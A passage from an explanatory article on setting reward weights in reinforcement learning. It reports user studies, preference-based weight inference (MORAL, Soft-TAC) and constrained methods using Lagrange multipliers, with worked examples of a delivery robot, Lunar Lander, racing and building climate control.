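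The 11 participants all held advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work. They saw 15 pairs of video clips along with an expert's preferences, and adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. All of them saw each clip's return under the current weights, and six also saw the alignment score. They could not train agents during the session. The researchers trained agents afterwards and measured how often the craft landed on the pad.

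| Group | Alignment score | Landing success | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
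| With the score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

Average success was 0.63 with the score and 0.20 without it (p = 0.042). Participants made about 44 adjustments on average with the score and 50 without it, so the score saved little work, although they found the task less demanding with it.

The difference depends on very few people, and the average of 0.20 comes entirely from one participant. If one more person in that group had written a perfect reward, the average would have been 0.40 and the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.2. The score also predicts results imperfectly. A reward that scored 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 always did.

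Those two rewards were nearly the same.

| Term | Weight in the reward that failed | Weight in the reward that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the pad | −1 | −1 |
| Speed | 0 | 0.1 |
| Tilt | −1 | −0.1 |
| Leg contact | 1 | 1 |
| Side engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Main engine | −0.1 | 0 |
| Crash | −10 | −10 |
| Safe landing | 10 | 10 |

The engine penalties apply at every step on which an engine fires, so although each is small compared with the landing bonus, firing one engine for 100 steps cancels out the bonus. That may be why the first reward failed, though its tilt penalty was also ten times as large. Comparing the returns of recorded clips might not reveal the problem, because the clips may not include the behavior the agent eventually learns.

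Four other participants wrote rewards that never produced a landing on the pad. Three of them gave a weight the wrong sign, which rescaling cannot fix. One gave crashing a weight of +20, and two gave distance from the pad a positive weight, which rewards the craft for moving away. One of those two had the alignment score on screen. The fourth participant's weights had the correct signs.

Among the four rewards that succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time, the weight on a safe landing ranged from half to 100 times the weight on distance, so participants did not have to find a precise ratio. Selder and colleagues similarly expect that people designing rewards for simulated arms will need only a few rounds of adjustment if they follow a few basic principles.

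### Wrong weights and wrong terms

Both test tasks supplied reward terms that were sufficient to solve them. The simple reward solves Hungry Thirsty, and Lunar Lander's default weights produced a successful landing every time. Participants' failures therefore came from the values they chose, not from the terms they were given. This makes the studies useful for examining how people set weights, but they can't show how often weights are the main problem in practice.

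The choice of tasks may also make failure look more common than it is. Muslimani and colleagues chose Hungry Thirsty in 2025 because practitioners were known to struggle with it, and the 2026 follow-up used Lunar Lander partly because its default weights differ so much in size that equal weights don't work. The studies share several authors, so they aren't fully independent evidence. Unlike the experiments with car buyers, none of them changed a term's unit or range to see whether practitioners would adjust its weight.

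In the driving papers, the reward terms themselves were often doubtful. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 reward functions encouraged a style of driving as well as results, for example by penalizing lane changes. Lowering the weight on a lane-change penalty reduces the harm, but the car will still sometimes stay in its lane when moving over would be safer. Other reward functions may count the same thing twice. If one term penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs, both penalize damage to the car, so neither weight alone determines how heavily that damage is penalized.

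A reward that fails to distinguish between outcomes is worse, because no weight can restore the distinction. Suppose a reward measures progress as the fraction of the route completed. A taxi that always drops its passengers halfway earns the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out. Most passengers would much prefer the second taxi, but raising the weight on progress raises both scores equally, so the designer needs a different term.

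This suggests a way to tell whether a reward produces bad behaviour because of its weights or its terms. If some set of weights on the existing terms would rank the important outcomes correctly, the weights are wrong. Otherwise, the terms are wrong. CARLA's reward has the wrong weights, since a large enough weight on damage would rank the parked car above the crash.

However, passing the test does not guarantee good training. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) studied reward functions that a language model wrote for a racing game. By changing only the weights, the researchers could make nearly all of these functions correlate almost perfectly with a reward that had trained a good driver, including the functions that had trained poor drivers. They then retrained agents on two of the reweighted functions and concluded that tuning the weights "is not always sufficient".

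## Methods that replace stated weights with comparisons or limits

A designer who can't say how much weight to give safety may still know which of two robots is better, or how safe a robot has to be. In several methods, the designer supplies one of these judgements and an algorithm sets the weights.

### Inferring weights from choices

Suppose the delivery robot's designer watches policy A, which hurries, and policy B, which takes care at crossings, and prefers B. If the designer's preferences follow a weighted sum, B must score higher, so w, the weight on deliveries, is below the breakpoint of 5/9. If the designer also prefers B to policy C, which stays parked, w must be above 1/3. These two comparisons are enough to choose the policy, so the designer doesn't have to state a weight.

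Weights inferred from choices also adjust to the units of the objectives. If the code awards 100 points for each delivery instead of 1, preferring B to A implies that w is below 1/81, which is equivalent to the earlier limit of 5/9.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) builds a full procedure around this idea. The designer first lists the objectives of a task and asks why each one matters. For example, avoiding tolls and taking fuel-efficient routes are both ways to reduce cost. The designer then chooses a measure for each resulting objective, such as trip time in seconds or cost in dollars. Where one measured quantity causes another, an algorithm picks the set that is easiest to measure and still accounts for the rest, which helps avoid double counting.

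To find the weights, the algorithm repeatedly picks a point near the middle of the weights that are still possible and constructs two outcomes whose comparison splits the region there. The robot's designer might first choose between one more delivery and one more safety point, which shows whether w is above or below 0.5. A designer who chose the safety point would next compare it with three deliveries, which shows whether w is below 0.25. Seven such questions narrow w to an interval less than 0.01 wide. The outcomes can be hypothetical, so nobody has to train a robot that produces them.

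Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict each other. This is because the algorithm asks only questions that earlier answers have left open, so even random answers would be consistent. A wrong answer can permanently rule out the right weights. Shi and Knox report no test with people.

### Allowing for wrong answers

*MORAL*, which infers weights for rewards learned from experts' demonstrations, treats each answer as evidence instead of proof. A person compares clips of the agent's behaviour during training, and the system assumes that the person prefers the first clip with probability

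1/(1 + exp(−d))

where d is the first clip's weighted score minus the second's. The agent trains on the average of the weights, each counted by how probable the answers so far make it.

Under this formula, large rewards make a single answer too decisive. For a comparison of B with A, d is 5 − 9w. The probability that the person prefers B is 0.62 if w is 0.5 and 0.40 if w is 0.6, so choosing B favours the lower weight by about 1.6 to 1. If the designer multiplies both rewards by ten, the same choice favours the lower weight by 55 to 1. The exchange rate between the objectives hasn't changed, but the formula now implies that the person almost never makes a mistake. The system's normalization keeps the scores moderate, but it can't ensure that the assumed error rate is right for a particular person.

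In one test of *MORAL*, an agent had to escort six lost people and spend its remaining time operating a fire extinguisher. The researchers simulated the person's answers, which put saving people first. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people but spent only 12 steps there. But *MORAL* also had the extinguisher reward and 50 demonstrations of rescues, so inferring weights may not explain the whole difference.

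The choice of clip pairs affected the results in a larger task. When the system picked pairs expected to rule out the most weights, more questions brought the agent closer to the simulated preferences. With randomly chosen pairs, 50 questions gave a worse match than 25. Replacing a tenth of the answers with random ones also made the match much worse.

Comparisons can only determine how the system combines the rewards it already has. In another test, the simulated person always preferred the clip in which the agent broke more vases. Both experts had avoided vases, so both learned rewards discouraged breaking them, and the agent broke fewer as training went on. This limit kept a malicious judge from teaching the agent to break vases, but it would also keep a well-meaning person from teaching it anything missing from the rewards.

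### Soft-TAC

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which helped practitioners tune weights by hand, measures how often a reward ranks pairs of runs as a person does. An algorithm can't easily maximize it by making small changes to the weights, because the score changes only when a pair switches order. Muslimani and colleagues therefore propose a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which trains the reward by minimizing

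loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the loss changes with the difference in returns.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual alternative to Soft-TAC, comes from the same probability formula as *MORAL*'s. It is much more sensitive to badly misranked pairs. If a reward puts the wrong run ahead by five points, the slope of the cross-entropy loss is 0.99, close to its maximum, so that pair strongly affects the weights. The slope of the Soft-TAC loss, with α at 1, is about 0.0002. Answers that strongly disagree with the reward therefore have almost no effect under Soft-TAC, which is useful if they are mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, wrong answers do not change the best reward as long as each pair gets the right answer more than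 half the time.

On Lunar Lander, the eight weights were learned from one person's judgements of 148 pairs of clips. Agents landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 per cent with cross-entropy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse than the default weights, and learned rewards also did much worse than the true reward on two simulated robot tasks.

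Results were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers learned one or two weights for each driving style and left the others fixed.

| Style | Weight learned | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Aggressive | Overtaking | 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Timid | Collision penalty | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With the "fast" weights, the average lap took 270.7 seconds under Soft-TAC, 277.7 under cross-entropy and 276.0 under the default. The aggressive Soft-TAC drivers collided and left the track more often than the default ones, but they didn't attempt significantly more overtakes.

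The progress weight of 7.0 produced fast laps, but nobody chose it as an exchange rate. The researchers labelled those pairs by lap time alone, so no label indicated how much of anything else to give up for speed. Raising the weight also keeps lowering the loss on pairs that the reward already ranks correctly, until the tanh curve flattens. The final value probably depends on α and on when training stopped, as well as on the preferences.

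### What comparisons can't identify

In these examples, the objectives are already defined. If an algorithm also has to learn the objectives from the comparisons, the answers only partly determine the objectives' scales.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* models a person who compares two runs and can call either one better, call them equally good, or call them incomparable because each is better on a different objective. A clear preference depends on the sum of the differences across objectives. The answer "incomparable" depends on how far apart those differences are, multiplied by the person's sensitivity to conflict. Only this product can be estimated from the answers, so large conflicts judged by an insensitive person look the same as small conflicts judged by a sensitive one.

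The designer therefore has to assume a sensitivity. If the robot's true value vectors are the usual ones and the designer assumes twice the true sensitivity, the method learns conflicts half as large as the real ones.

| Policy | True values | Learned values | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (7.5, 2.5) | 10 |
| B | (6, 5) | (5.75, 5.25) | 11 |
| C | (0, 8) | (2, 6) | 8 |

The sums are correct, so equal weights still select the policy this person likes best. But if someone later applies other weights to the learned objectives, a weight of w acts like 0.5 + c(w − 0.5) on the true objectives, where c is the true sensitivity divided by the assumed one. When c is 0.5, each weight moves the trade-off only half as far from equality as it should. A weight of 0.9 on deliveries then acts like 0.7, and B is best for weights between 0.17 and 0.61 instead of between 0.33 and 0.56. If c is below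 1/3, no weight from 0 to 1 selects the parked robot.

With two objectives, the method also doesn't identify which learned objective is which, so someone has to inspect them before putting 0.9 on "deliveries". With three or more, it may return mixtures of them. In an illustration using 5,000 simulated comparisons on a small grid, the learned rewards closely resembled the true ones with two objectives. When a third objective, avoiding obstacles, was added, part of its penalty showed up in the learned rewards for reaching a target and reaching the top row, so a weight on reaching the target would partly be a weight on avoiding obstacles.

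*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* has a teacher judge which run is better under a given set of weights. This ties each answer to particular weights, but a human teacher would first have to know what, for example, a weight of 0.7 on safety meant. The experiments avoid this problem by using a program that answers from the true rewards.

### Limits and prices

The robot's designer could instead ask for as many deliveries as possible with a safety score of at least 5. B and C meet this limit, and B makes more deliveries, so the robot takes care at crossings. Rescoring each delivery as 100 points does not affect this choice. If the unit of safety changes, the designer only has to convert the limit.

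The limit also keeps the robot careful when its brakes improve slightly, a change that made it hurry under a fixed weight. If the brakes improved enough for hurrying to score 7.5, the limit would allow the robot to hurry.

A common way to enforce a limit is to maximize

deliveries + λ(safety − 5)

where λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm finds by itself. It raises λ when safety is below the limit and lowers λ, though never below zero, when safety is above it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation." In the example, the price is the number of deliveries the robot must give up for one more safety point. The table assumes that the robot can mix policies across shifts.

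| Safety limit | Best policy | Deliveries | Price of a safety point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Half A, half B | 8 | 0.8 deliveries |
| 5 | B | 6 | 0.8 to tighten up to here, 2 to go further |
| 6.5 | Half B, half C | 3 | 2 deliveries |
| 9 | None | – | – |

The exchange rate along the edge from A to B is 0.8 deliveries per safety point, because moving from A to B loses four deliveries and gains five safety points. The breakpoint weight of 5/9 implies the same rate. A designer who sets a limit chooses the safety score and has to accept the resulting exchange rate, which is the reverse of setting weights.

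Because A and B tie when the multiplier λ is 0.8, the search for λ can oscillate. Suppose the safety score must be at least 4. When λ is below 0.8, the robot hurries and scores 0 for safety, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.8, the robot takes care and scores 5, so λ falls again. Over time the robot takes care on about four fifths of its shifts, and its average safety score is 4. This meets a limit on the average, but the robot still scores 0 on about one shift in five.

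The units also affect the search, though not the final choice. If each delivery is worth 100 points, λ has to reach 80 instead of 0.8, which takes 100 times as many steps of the same size. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces the oscillation by also making the multiplier respond to the current violation and how fast it is changing. The paper adds a version that does not depend on the relative scales of reward and cost.

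Designers can also limit how often an event may happen, so they don't have to invent a scale for it. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposed this for video games after finding that hand-designed rewards worked poorly as the desired behaviour became more complex. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to GRPO. In one task, an agent crossing a grid may step on lava in at most 1 per cent of episodes.

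They found that GRPO's normalization interferes with the multipliers. If the algorithm adds the rewards and costs before normalizing, a rare violation has little influence, just as a reward that varies little has little influence under fixed weights. Raising one multiplier also changes the standard deviation of the total, which changes the effect of all the others. Normalizing each reward and cost separately before adding them made learning more stable. However, a distorted multiplier does less lasting harm than a distorted fixed weight, because the algorithm can keep raising the multiplier until the agent meets the limit.

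### Limits against tuned weights

Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, compared the two approaches on heating and cooling in simulated commercial buildings. The official score gave discomfort a weight of 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions 0.2 each. Their controller used a model of the building to plan each action. One version had to keep every zone's temperature within its comfort band whenever possible, while an otherwise identical version added a weighted penalty for leaving the band. The penalty weights are in the planner's own units, and lower scores are better.

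| Treatment of comfort | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Weight of 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Weight of 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Weight of 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
| Weight of 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

A weight of 10,000 was best on the training scenarios, by 0.2 per cent, but it was 3.9 per cent worse than the limit on the unseen buildings. In Phoenix, the score was 11.6 per cent worse. The weight needed to maintain comfort differs between buildings and climates, and in some of the new ones it was above 10,000. A weight of 100,000 transferred to the unseen buildings because it was high enough to act as a limit.

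The limit did well partly because the official score valued comfort so highly. Chen and colleagues estimated that each extra unit of discomfort saved about 0.15 units of weighted energy and carbon costs, while the score deducted 0.6 for it. When they recalculated the scores with a comfort weight below 0.15, a suitable penalty beat the limit by up to 28 per cent. Similarly, a limit of 5 is right for the robot only if a safety point is worth between 0.8 and 2 deliveries.

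They also trained neural-network controllers with PPO. With the official weights, the network did not learn to keep the buildings comfortable, although they estimated that a perfect optimizer would have done so. Correcting each action with the building model kept zones comfortable from the start, but a network trained with a multiplier overtook that version after longer training. They ran each setup only two or three times and did not tune the fixed weight, so a larger one might have worked. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a well-chosen fixed penalty kept a four-legged robot within its tilt limits throughout training, as two adaptive methods did.

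### What someone still has to decide

Comparisons can give different weights depending on which outcomes people see. For the designer who valued the first five safety points most, questions about small changes would cause the same trouble as stating a single exchange rate. Truthful answers about a dangerous robot would give weights that leave the robot parked, while truthful answers about a fairly safe one would give weights that make it hurry. Comparing the three policies directly leads to B, the policy this designer prefers, which is a reason to include real candidates among the pairs as well as hypothetical ones.

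A limit suits this designer better, but someone has to choose its value. If the limit were a safety score of 9, which no policy can reach, a multiplier would keep rising while the robot stayed parked. When Chen and colleagues' controller can't meet its limit, it minimizes the violation first and the cost second, which would also leave the robot in the depot. Exceeding the limit also earns no reward, so the robot would choose 6.1 deliveries with a safety score of 5 over 6 deliveries with a score of 8 if both scores met the limit.

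An arbitrary limit can imply an exchange rate that the designer would reject, but the multiplier shows what that rate is. Suppose the designer sets the limit at 6.5 and training returns a multiplier of two deliveries per safety point. A designer who would give up only one delivery for a point should lower the limit to 5. The designer still needs an opinion about the exchange rate, but only has to judge whether two deliveries per point is too many.
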